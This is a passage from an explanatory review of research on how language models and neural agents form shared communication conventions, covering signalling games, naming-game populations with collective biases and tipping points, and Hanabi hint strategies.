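### Senders that change a working code

Notebooks also introduced a problem. With 27 messages, players with notebooks averaged 76.7 percent in rounds 101 to 150 but 65.3 percent in the last 50. Talebirad and colleagues read the senders' notebooks and found senders reassigning established messages to different objects, which they call convention drift. If a sender swaps the messages for two objects, the receiver is likely to misread both at first, and its record of recent rounds then supports both the old and new meanings.

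The sender's input stayed at about 780 tokens from round 25 on, so the players weren't running out of context space. Rewriting the notebook every round may have encouraged drift by giving the sender 200 chances to change an entry. But the lists, which kept each entry until a player edited it, worked even worse. Talebirad and colleagues suggest telling senders never to change a mapping that works, but they haven't tested this.

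### Whether the letters stand for features

A code for these objects can be a plain list of eight names, or its parts can carry meaning, so that one letter gives the colour and another the shape. Talebirad and colleagues looked for the second kind with two measures. The first, topographic similarity, measures whether objects that share more features get messages that share more letters. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an arbitrary list. The second is the mutual information between one letter position and one feature, which is at most 1 bit because each feature has two values.

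Most pairs used something close to a plain list, and structure was not associated with success. With 27 messages, the codes of players without a notebook had a topographic similarity of 0.35, compared with zero for players with one, and one letter position carried 0.94 bits about one feature. The sender therefore conveyed one feature, such as colour, almost every time, but most objects still shared a message with another object.

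The clearest exception was a notebook run with 25 messages. Its sender wrote in English in its notebook that A meant red, C blue, D circle, E square and B small, and that it would use colour and shape first and "size only if needed". If it had sent only colour and shape, the small and large versions of each object would have shared a message, and the pair could have scored at most 79 percent. The run reached 88 percent, which is consistent with the sender mentioning size when both versions were on show. The receiver never adopted the rule and kept a plain list of messages.

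### Two different models and a third that writes their prompts

Two copies of the same model may match because they share habits. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, used two models from different developers, GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read each player's scored rounds separately and rewrote that player's instructions. Neither player's weights changed.

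In their first game, the objects were the 4,096 possible strings of four letters from an alphabet of eight. There were also 4,096 possible messages, each a string of 12 symbols of two kinds, so there were just enough to give every object its own. The pair still identified 90.6 percent of objects it had never seen in play, choosing from eight candidates. A receiver that only matched patterns of repeated letters, without knowing the code, would have scored 58.9 percent. The players succeeded by giving each letter its own block of three symbols, so a correct round could teach the receiver up to four letters. A limited channel seems to be a much smaller obstacle when the code follows a rule than when the players must agree on a name for each object separately.

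The second game was harder, even though it had 256 messages for only 216 objects. Each object had three letters from an alphabet of six. Encoding each letter separately would have taken nine binary symbols, but a message had only eight, so the natural solution was to read the object as a number in base six and write that number in binary. At first, the pair got 11.2 percent right with 20 candidates. When Anand and colleagues gave the receiver the sender's rule, it scored 96.8 percent, so the main difficulty was finding the rule. Three correct rounds are usually enough to single out one rule of this type, but the receiver's window of 19 rounds contained an average of 1.17 correct rounds.

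Anand and colleagues then tried the kind of fix that Talebirad and colleagues had proposed. While rewriting the sender's prompt, they subtracted points for using the same message for two objects, and the sender settled on a nearly collision-free rule in four of seven attempts. They also kept correct rounds in the receiver's window for longer. With both changes, one of ten runs reached 87.8 percent, while the other nine averaged 14.1 percent. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over rewriting the receiver's prompt, with a sender that had already settled on a rule, all four runs succeeded, averaging 87.3 percent.

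Success therefore depended heavily on a model that wasn't playing. In the first game, the same model wrote both players' prompts, though in separate sessions, so the prompts may have matched partly because that model tends to make similar choices. The finished prompts stated the codes in plain text, and the successful pairs could use the codes without the record of past rounds.

### When messages can be any length

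The players must be brief because each message holds only two or three letters. Psychologists have long studied how people communicate without such a limit. In a reference game, one player describes a picture so that the other can pick it out from a set, and the same pictures recur across rounds. People start with long descriptions and soon cut them to a few words that their partner will recognise from earlier rounds.

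*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models and mixed pairs. The partners took turns describing ten tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. Each tangram came up five times over 50 rounds, and the partners saw the right answer after every round.

Pairs of people cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6 while their accuracy rose from 81 to 93 percent. The accuracy of model pairs rose much more, from 56 to 99 percent, but their descriptions shortened only from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs rose from 54 to only about 70 percent, with messages of about 30 words. People mostly used comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while the models tended to describe the geometry.

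Jones and colleagues then told the model to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Pairs of models did so and kept their high accuracy. In mixed pairs, messages became as short as those between people, but the pairs remained less accurate and reused fewer words. Message length was therefore only part of the difference between people and the model. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting the pictures.

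Models that repeat each other's wording haven't necessarily agreed on anything. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 partners with GPT-5 models from different pairs that had described the same figure at about the same stage of the game. Wording overlapped as much between models that had never played together as between real partners. Among people, real partners overlapped more, and the gap grew over time. The models' common wording therefore seems to come from habits they brought to the game. The model pairs succeeded in 95 percent of rounds, using about 129 words a round, compared with about 21 for people. Jones and colleagues argue that their models learned from each other, since accuracy started at only 56 percent, but they didn't compare models from different pairs in this way.

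Models don't always improve with repetition either. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs match 12 pictures of baskets in order four times, with the same partner describing each time. Accuracy fell from 92 to 77 percent for pairs of GPT-5.2 models, partly because the describer sometimes took the baskets in the wrong order. It rose from 80 to over 90 percent for pairs of people. Jones and colleagues used a low reasoning setting, while Zeng and colleagues switched off the model's built-in reasoning, although their prompt still had it reason step by step before each message or move. In small follow-up tests with the built-in reasoning switched on, accuracy stayed mostly above 90 percent, so the setting may account for some of the decline.

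### Training models to be brief

Models tend not to shorten a description that works unless they are trained to. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a word-guessing version of the game. The models did not become more concise, and often wrote more as the game went on. The researchers then trained two of them on television scripts, in which characters refer to the same thing more briefly the second time. Afterward, Gemma's messages shrank by 26 percent over a game and Llama's by 14 percent. People still ended with much shorter messages, at 17 characters compared with Gemma's 31.

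In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker model without human conversations. They had two models play together, sampled four descriptions per turn, and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest one the listener understood. In games with people, the trained speaker shortened its descriptions of photographs by 41 percent while its success rate rose by about 15 percent. For tangrams, its descriptions became 29 percent shorter and its success rose by 27 percent. Training for success alone made descriptions 7 percent longer over a game, and training for brevity alone made them harder to understand.

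Newer models can do something similar without training if long messages are penalized. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one player sees the symptoms of a fictional alien and the other knows the treatments. Each character they send uses up one second of the time they have to save it. With 2,000 seconds, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote ordinary English and succeeded in 92 percent of rounds. With 150 seconds, they often invented codes. One GPT-5.4 pair used "@L12gA" for a treatment that takes a long sentence to describe in English. The best Opus pair saved the alien in 80 percent of rounds, but most pairs with 150 seconds usually failed.

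The models developed these codes only when they could discuss the game between rounds without penalty. These discussions let them define their symbols openly, which Talebirad and colleagues' players never could. Two weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, invented no codes even with the discussions. They also struggled with the task when they had plenty of time, so an inability to invent codes doesn't fully explain their failure.

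Learning an existing code was easier than inventing one. After 14 rounds, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one player with a newcomer who had seen up to ten rounds of play but none of the discussions. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and some sent messages such as "P7?" to ask what a symbol meant. Even Llama learned some of the codes that Sonnet pairs had invented. The players had no reason to hide anything, but someone who saw only their messages would have had trouble understanding them.

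## Groups of agents settling on one name

Two fixed partners can build a code because they meet repeatedly. In the naming game, partners keep changing, and the whole group must settle on one name even though each player interacts with only one other player at a time.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, gave this game to groups of 24 copies of the same model. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random. Each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each then learns what the other chose, and remembers only its last five meetings. The agents get no reward for agreement across the group, and the prompt doesn't mention a group. It describes a 100-round game against a single "Player 2". The letters appear in a new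 random order each time, so always choosing the first one doesn't help.

An agent learns at most log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, from seeing its partner's choice among ten letters, so its memory of five meetings holds at most 17 bits about its partners. It sees each choice only after both agents have chosen, which is too late to help in the current meeting.

Groups of agents settled on a single letter with each of the four models tested (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). All but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 population rounds. If a population round means as many meetings as there are agents, as it does in the team's later work, that is about 360 meetings, or 30 per agent. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, in a similar number of population rounds, and so did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

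### How an early accident spreads

Ashery and colleagues compared their groups with an older mathematical version of the game. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) sets out its rules. Each player starts with an empty list of names. When two players meet, one speaks and the other listens. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it to its list.

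Here is one way a game between four players could go.

| Meeting | Ann's list | Bob's list | Cal's list | Dee's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann says F to Bob | F | F | – | – |
| 2. Cal says J to Dee | F | F | J | J |
| 3. Ann says F to Cal | F | F | J, F | J |
| 4. Cal says F to Bob | F | F | F | J |
| 5. Ann says F to Dee | F | F | F | J, F |
| 6. Bob says F to Dee | F | F | F | F |

After two meetings, F and J are level. In the fourth, Cal picks between them at random and says F. Bob already knows F, so Cal drops J, and now only Dee has J. If Cal had said J, Bob would have added it to his list and the two names would still have been level. After the sixth meeting, nobody has J, so it can't come back.

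Language models start out with a simpler rule. When Llama 3.1 agents had only two letters to choose from, Q and M, they repeated their letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match in their first meeting. After a mismatch, they switched to their partner's letter 97.3 percent of the time. If agents always followed this rule and looked only at their last meeting, the group would never agree, because mismatched pairs would swap letters and the number of agents set to choose each letter would stay the same.

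Agreement must therefore come from longer memories. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash's choices fit a rule of picking the letter that recent partners used most often. Under this rule, an early lead tends to grow. If 60 percent of agents are using M, there is about a 68 percent chance that most of an agent's last five partners used M, in which case the agent will pick M too.

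### A bias that single agents don't show

Ashery and colleagues found that groups settled on some letters far more often than others, although every letter earned the same reward. This happened even when single agents with empty memories had no clear preference. The table shows their results for Q and M.

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs won by M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
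| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Claude's result is weak evidence of bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. The Llama results are much clearer. Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less often than Q at first, yet they settled on M in every run.

The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. Suppose two Llama 3.1 agents meet, and Ann picks M while Bob picks Q. When they meet again, each switches to the other's letter, so they mismatch again. According to the probabilities Ashery and colleagues measured, Ann now picks M 84.8 percent of the time. Bob has the same history with the letters reversed, so he would pick Q just as often if the model treated the letters alike, but he picks it only 45.1 percent of the time.

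The two agents produced one M in their last meeting, but their next choices will include an average of 0.848 + 0.549, or about 1.4. Across the common histories that end in a mismatch at the second meeting, the average is about 1.25. M therefore gains ground when agents disagree, although neither agent preferred it at the start.

It is unclear why the model treats the two letters differently. A version of Llama 3.1 that hadn't been trained to act as an assistant also developed a bias, so that training can't be the only cause. Biases also appeared when the names were random strings of six characters.

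Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied much larger groups in a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024), because each meeting has four possible outcomes. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated agents that drew their choices from these probabilities.

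The agents chose between the words in eleven pairs taken from a test for stereotypes. Interaction sometimes strengthened an agent's initial preference and sometimes reversed it. For example, Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups of different models could also settle on different words. Given "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

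Larger groups were more predictable. A chance event like Cal's choice can decide the outcome among four players, but in a large group such events largely cancel out, and even a small bias toward one word is enough to determine the result. Above a certain size, every group that agreed chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

### How many holdouts it takes

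Once a group has a convention, a few agents that refuse to follow it can sometimes overturn it. Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. The table shows the smallest committed share that made the rest of the group switch.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
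| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 12.5% (6 agents) | 2% (1 agent) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 42% (10) | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 21% (5) | 21% (5) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 67% (16) | 46% (11) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the name Q without any committed agents. Claude, which had the weakest bias, needed the same number of committed agents to switch names in either direction. In Llama 2 groups, committed agents had to make up two thirds of the group to overturn the name M. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings and their test had three runs instead of ten.

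In experiments with people, the tipping point, the share of a group needed to overturn a convention, is about 25 percent. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, reran the game with 12 open-weight models and could estimate a tipping point for seven. Two tipped at 20 percent and five needed at least 30 percent. In two other models, the convention survived every minority tested, up to 40 percent. Bin Tareaf notes that none of the models fell within the human range of 21 to 25 percent, but one agent in a group of 24 is about 4 percentage points, so the two models at 20 percent hardly differ from people.

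The position of committed agents in a network can matter more than their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. On the network where the number of neighbours varied most between agents, the median tipping point was 16 percent when the committed agents were placed at random. It fell to 3 percent when they were placed in the positions with the most neighbours and rose to 35 percent when they were placed in those with the fewest.

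The network connecting the agents also occasionally changed which name won. Groups of 100,000 simulated GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" when any two agents could meet, but always on "he" when each agent had only four neighbours.

### Whether agreement is surprising

One objection is that agents rewarded for choosing the same name will do so. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued similarly in 2025 that consensus is trivial when agents repeat a successful name. They also argued that models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known result.

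The original researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). When asked, every model they tested took the game to have one partner. Keeping the first successful name is sensible with one partner, but in a group it would hinder agreement because different pairs would keep different names. A memorised rule to keep the winning name also wouldn't explain why a few holdouts can overturn it.

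The reply shows that the reward alone doesn't produce agreement, but it doesn't show that agreement takes much intelligence. The four players in the worked example agreed by keeping lists of names and deleting some of them. So a group settling on one name is weak evidence of anything special about language models. But the payoffs are the same for every name, so they can't explain which one wins, how fast it spreads or how hard it is to overturn. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) makes the related point that the original study wasn't designed to show where models' norms come from.

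Groups don't always agree on a name. In Bin Tareaf's tests, 10 of the 12 models formed conventions. Llama 3.1 8B never did under the standard prompt but always did when told to be self-interested. Phi-3 mini agreed in 90 percent of runs when its character description was written as a sentence, but in none when it was presented as a table. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert put 16 Gemini agents on networks where each agent had three neighbours and found that more centralised networks kept more competing letters. In the more centralised networks, groups with longer memories settled faster but stayed divided.

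Agents can agree before they have learned anything from each other, so speed can be misleading. Six of Bin Tareaf's models formed a convention within 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. In the five whose records were kept, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 meetings. Models reach the same kind of agreement with no signal at all. When each agent saw the list in its own order, these five took 75 to 129 meetings to form a convention but still settled on the same name as before, so they also shared a preference for the name itself. The older mathematical model took a median of 2,076 meetings.

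Temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, also affects how quickly agents agree on a name. De Nobili and colleagues kept the rules of the mathematical version but let a language model decide whether the listener accepted a name. Higher temperature slowed agreement in groups of 150 Llama 3.1 8B agents but sped it up among Phi-3 agents. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 agents collected more than 30 names each and still hadn't agreed after 175,000 meetings.

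All of these naming games used small models or models released by early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how quickly the leading models of late 2026 would agree or how easily a minority could sway them.

### Agents that both speak and listen

In the naming game, all agents have the same role. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when some agents only speak and others only listen. The agents were small neural networks trained from scratch. A speaker and a listener saw the same ten photographs of faces, and the speaker sent one of 100 symbols (at most 6.6 bits) to tell the listener which face was the target.

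The researchers trained groups of ten agents until they succeeded 95 percent of the time. This took about 500,000 interactions when agents switched between speaking and listening, and about 20 million when five always spoke and five always listened. Conventionality, the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene, was 74 percent with switching roles and 16 percent with fixed ones.

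Groups with fixed roles succeeded without sharing a language. Each listener learned to understand every speaker's own vocabulary, and speakers had no reason to change symbols that worked. An agent that both speaks and listens uses the same internal representations for each, so what it learns from listening also changes how it speaks.

Agents that switched roles were also trained to imitate the symbols they heard, but this explains only part of the difference. After 2 million interactions, their conventionality was 83 percent with imitation and 68 percent without it. Adding imitation to groups with fixed roles raised conventionality only from 14 to 19 percent.

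In a simpler game with colours, newcomers learned a language faster when it was more widely shared. A new listener needed about 10,000 interactions to learn the least conventional languages and fewer than 5,000 to learn the most conventional. Large groups could also share a language, with conventionality reaching 92 percent among 1,000 agents when scenes had only two objects.

Designers can also supply part of the convention. In *SIGN* (Zhang and Woisetschläger, 2026), language models played a naming game either in free text or in a prescribed message format. Groups using the format converged faster and reached up to 5.8 times as much agreement. If agreement is a percentage, it can't exceed 100, so the free-text groups in that best case agreed at most about 17 percent of the time, and the large ratio partly reflects how poorly they did.

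## Card games in which moves carry the message

A move in a card game changes the state of play, unlike a letter in the naming game, which serves only to match a partner's letter. A partner can also infer more from the move than the rules require.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outward so that each player sees every hand except their own. The deck has five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a pile for each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for each card it adds, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names one colour or rank and identifies every card of that colour or rank in one partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint and regains one for each discard. It also has three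 lives and loses one whenever a player plays a card that doesn't fit on its pile. Under the standard rules, which *The Convention Gap* (2026) calls strict scoring, a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

### What a hint means beyond its words

Suppose Alice opens a two-player game by telling Bob that one of his cards is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if Bob ignores the cards he can see, there is a 30 percent chance that he can play the red card. But Alice could choose from up to ten hints, and Bob can consider why she chose this one. If he knows that she only hints at cards that are ready to play, he can conclude that the card is a red 1.

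*Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) describes this convention as highly intuitive for people. A hint about a specific card probably means "play it now". If nobody has used a token to hint at a card, it is probably worthless, so a player who has to discard usually picks the oldest card without a hint.

Competitive players rely less on intuition. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026), an online community publishes a system of conventions and teaches it to new players. Good record-keeping can't replace such a system. In *the depth of hanabi* (2023), a player recalls moving to a website that tracked every past hint and everything each player knew about their cards. But the conventions of the player's group remained poor, so its play was "still mostly about guesswork" and it rarely got a perfect score.

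### One hint for every partner

Under the usual conventions, a player's hint informs one partner about one card. With a method borrowed from puzzles in which people guess the colour of their own hats, a player can inform every partner with a single hint.

In a small example from *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi*, Alice's partners Bob, Carol and Dan each want to know whether their leftmost card is playable. The four agree in advance that Alice will count the playable leftmost cards she sees, then give a colour hint if the count is even and a rank hint if it is odd. It doesn't matter who gets the hint or which cards it points out.

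Suppose Carol's and Dan's leftmost cards are playable and Bob's isn't. Alice counts two playable cards and gives a colour hint, which means the count is even. Bob also sees two, so his own card can't be playable. Carol sees only one playable card, Dan's, so hers must be playable to make the count even. Dan reasons the same way about his own card.

The method also works with larger numbers. Each partner has an instruction numbered from 0 to m − 1. Alice announces the sum of all the instructions modulo m, which is the remainder after dividing by m. Each partner subtracts the instructions they can see for the others from this number, again modulo m, and is left with their own.

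*How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015) uses this method for five players with m = 8. Instructions 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" for the same four cards. To announce a number from 0 to 3, the hinter gives a rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player to their left. Colour hints to the same players stand for 4 to 7. Every partner holds cards, so all eight hints are possible whenever the team has a token.

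In the article's example, the four instructions are 0, 4, 0 and 2. They add up to 6, so the hinter gives a colour hint to the third player to their left.

| Partner's instruction | Sum of the other three | 6 minus that sum | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | Play first card |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Discard first card |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | Play first card |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Play third card |

The choice among eight hints carries 3 bits, yet four partners each learn an instruction that would take 3 bits to send separately. The hint encodes the sum of the four instructions, modulo 8, and each partner can subtract the other three because they see the hands that determine them. Someone who saw the hint but no hands would learn only the sum, which would carry zero bits about any one instruction if the instructions were independent and equally likely.

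An instruction can become outdated before a player acts on it. If one hint tells two partners to play their red 2s, the second to play makes an error. Under the article's strategy, players therefore follow an instruction to play a card only if no card has been played since the hint, or if one card has been played and the team has made fewer than two errors. This strategy averaged 23 points in a million simulated games.

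A second strategy uses the same sum to tell players what their cards are. For example, if a card could be any of 16 cards, the players can divide these into eight pairs, and the holder learns from the number, which runs from 0 to 7, which pair the card belongs to. The strategy's own groups are less even, so some hints identify a card at once, but two hints always identify any card that is still useful. The strategy averaged 24.68 points and got a perfect score in about three quarters of games. Simulated players who cheated by looking at their own hands averaged 24.87, so relying on hints lowered the average by only about 0.2 points.

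Jeff Wu's program distinguishes more hints by also considering whether a hint points out the partner's leftmost card. With four players, this gives at least 9 possible announcements and often 12, so each carries 3.2 to 3.6 bits. The program gets a perfect score in about 90 percent of games.

In these simulations, all players follow the same program, so they share the code from the start. A newcomer who knew only the usual human conventions would take a colour hint as advice to play a card, when it might stand for a sum of 6. Numbers can be assigned to the eight hints in 40,320 ways, and the newcomer would have to learn which one the others use.

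### Language models at the full game

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi. Teams of two to five copies of a model played ten games at each team size. The study compared three prompts, named after Sherlock Holmes, Watson and Mycroft. The table gives approximate average scores for two models, calculated partly from the differences the paper reports.

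| Prompt | What each player gets | Grok-3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | The current state of play and what hints have directly revealed | 14 | 14 |
| Sherlock | Also a list of what each card could still be, strategy advice and instructions to calculate probabilities | 17 | 15 |
| Mycroft | Its own notes from its previous turn, in place of the list | 15 | 11 |

Under the Watson prompt, models trained to reason before answering generally scored above 13, and the others below 10. The Sherlock prompt helped nearly all the reasoning models but lowered the score of every other model except Mistral Medium 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, lost about 4 points. These models' answers often became confused when they had to calculate probabilities as well as choose a move.

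Scores fell under the Mycroft prompt, which shows that many errors came from poor record-keeping. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as much as o4-mini, while o3 lost only 1.2 points. But even with the Sherlock prompt, the best teams averaged only 15 to 18 points. Like the people who used the website, these teams had help tracking the cards but still had to decide what a partner meant by a hint.

These scores would be lower if a team got zero for losing its last life, which Hayler and colleagues note is the rule in earlier research on cooperation with new partners. Ramesh and colleagues let such a team keep the points it had. A team that reached 15 points in every game but lost its last life in two games out of ten would average 15 under their rule and 12 if those two games counted as zero. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026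 can do.

Ramesh and colleagues also put one Grok-3-mini player in teams of o4-mini players. Under the Mycroft prompt, the mixed teams' average score was between that of the all-Grok-3-mini teams and that of the all-o4-mini teams. In Cat and Dog, by contrast, networks trained in separate pairs often failed completely when they swapped partners. A likely reason for the difference is that language models rely on the literal meaning of hints and on widely known conventions, which a different model can also follow. However, Ramesh and colleagues tested only one combination of models.

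### Learning conventions from recorded games

Training on game data can teach a model new conventions. Ramesh and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini. Its score under the Sherlock prompt rose by 21 percent, from about 4.8 to 5.8 points. After training, the model reliably hinted at 1s early in the game and played them, which it had rarely done before.

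They then trained the original Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries moves and learns from the rewards they earn. The rewards came from another language model's ratings of the possible moves in o3's games. This worked much better. The score rose to about 12.3 under the Sherlock prompt and from 1.7 to 8.3 under the Mycroft prompt. Each average covers only 20 games, but the gains are large. The trained model still scored about 3 points below o4-mini.

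The training also helped in a version of the group number game, where players' numbers must add up to a hidden target and the only feedback is "too high" or "too low". Groups of ten copies won 73 percent of 200 games, up from 61 percent, and a repeat gave almost the same result. Hanabi conventions don't help in that game, so the model must also have learned something more general. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether it had become better at working with a different model.

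### A life lost to two conventions

Hayler and colleagues used a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours, ranks 1 to 3, three hint tokens and one life. The maximum score is 9, and losing the life reduces the score to zero.

In one game, GPT-5.2 held two 1s. The older was yellow and useless, because the team had already played a yellow 1. An earlier hint had identified it as a 1. The newer was red and playable. Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1", which pointed out both cards. It reasoned that GPT-5.2 already had this information about the older card, so the hint would inform it about the newer one.

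GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner wouldn't point out a useless card. Human players call this convention the Good Touch Principle, under which the team eventually plays every card it hints at. GPT-5.2 concluded that both 1s were playable, played the older one first and lost the game with a score of zero. Playing the older card first was another convention, which the two models hadn't agreed on.

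GPT-5.2 risked the whole game by relying on a convention that Gemini wasn't following. The literal meaning of the hint didn't justify the risk, because the older card had at most a 50 percent chance of being playable. Each colour has three 1s, and GPT-5.2 could see two red 1s and two green 1s in Gemini's hand and a yellow 1 on the table. That left one red 1, at most one green 1 and two yellow 1s that it couldn't see.

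Gemini could have hinted "red", which would have pointed out only the playable card. But that hint would have given GPT-5.2 the colour and not the rank, so GPT-5.2 would have needed the "play it now" convention to determine that the card was a 1.

Language models scored well below 7.7, the average that neural networks trained for this version of Hanabi have reached. Neither of the texts about coordination that helped in Cat and Dog raised the models' scores here. A player who avoided every move that depends on an unstated interpretation would have few useful hints left.

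### When the scoring points to one code

A still smaller game, Tiny Hanabi, has no hints. Each of two players gets a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before also choosing A, B or C. The score depends on both cards and both choices. Two Bs always score 8. To score 10 every time, the first player has to choose A with one card and C with the other, so that the choice also reveals the card.

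In the original game, the only such code that works is A for card 2 and C for card 1. If the first player chooses C with card 2 and the second player holds card 1, the score is zero whatever the second player does. Hayler and colleagues also changed the scoring so that the reverse code works just as well. The table shows average scores for programs written by language models.

| Version | Program paired with itself | Programs by different models |
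|---|---|---|
| One code always scores 10 | 9.48 | 6.48 |
| Two codes always score 10 | 9.87 | 9.53 |

Programs by different models did worse when the scoring made one code the best. With two equally good codes, they agreed on the alphabetical one. In the original game, some programs followed the scoring and others followed the alphabet. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote a program that used A for card 1 and B for card 2. It called this convention "natural" and accepted an expected score of 9. Pairs of programs by different models averaged less than the 8 points they could have scored by always choosing B.

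### Sending a poker hand with tokens

The Gang is a cooperative poker game in which players take numbered tokens to show how strong they think their hands are. Players are meant to judge the strength of each other's hands from the tokens they take, but they can easily violate the spirit of the game. For instance, a player could reveal a card's rank by holding a token for that many seconds.

In an informal test in 2026, a hobbyist simplified the game and asked language models how they would play it. Four players see five shared cards, and each has two private cards. Four tokens are numbered 0 to 3, and each player must end up with the one that matches the number of players with worse hands. On each turn, a player can pass, take a token from the table or another player, or return their own. The players may communicate only through these moves. The game ends when everyone holds a token or after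 50 rounds.

GPT-5.5 proposed that players send the exact rank of each hand. Poker hands fall into 7,462 ranks, so naming one takes about 12.9 bits. If nobody takes token 3, the game can't end early, and a player can still pass or take token 0, 1 or 2. These four moves can stand for the digits 0 to 3. A player needs seven turns to name a rank, because six allow only 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences, while seven allow 4⁷ = 16,384. If the four players take turns sending their full ranks, everyone knows all four after 28 rounds and can work out who should take which token.

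Suppose a player's hand has rank 5,000, which is 1032020 in base 4. The player takes token 0, passes, takes token 2, takes token 1 and passes. The next digit is 2, which means "take token 1", but the player already holds that token, and the plan doesn't cover this case. One solution is to let "return" stand for the digit of the token in hand, which keeps four moves available on every turn. The player then returns token 1 and passes.

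The players need to work out only the order of their hands, not the exact cards. Without ties, four hands can be ordered in 24 ways, so specifying one takes about 4.6 bits, although no player knows the order at the start. The hobbyist wrote a program that always finished within seven rounds.

The channel is therefore much larger than the players need. With four usable moves, each player could send 100 bits over 50 rounds. But GPT-5.5's plan works only if all four players agree on which digit each move stands for (24 possibilities), the order in which they send (24), whether the first digit sent has the largest or smallest place value (2), and whether rank 0 is the best or worst hand (2). That makes 2,304 versions of the plan. Some choices have an obvious answer, such as letting Player 0 go first, but one mismatch can make the message unreadable. The spare rounds don't fix a mismatch, because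 the players get no feedback until the game is over. In the ten-round version of Cat and Dog, by contrast, players could correct a wrong reading after the first round.

The hobbyist asked four models which protocol everyone would settle on without discussing it, and each gave a different answer, although GPT-5.5 predicted "near-perfect convergence among strong LLMs". Claude Opus 4.7 noted that a plan for sending exact hands required too many arbitrary choices. It recommended that players claim the token they think they deserve and yield if someone later challenges them, which conveys less but needs less prior agreement.

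The test had only about one run per model, so it doesn't show how often two copies of the same model would choose the same protocol. The models also described their strategies rather than playing them. Still, the four different answers show that a model can find a way to send all the information it needs without knowing whether its partners could read it.

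## One word or one number before a game with conflicting interests

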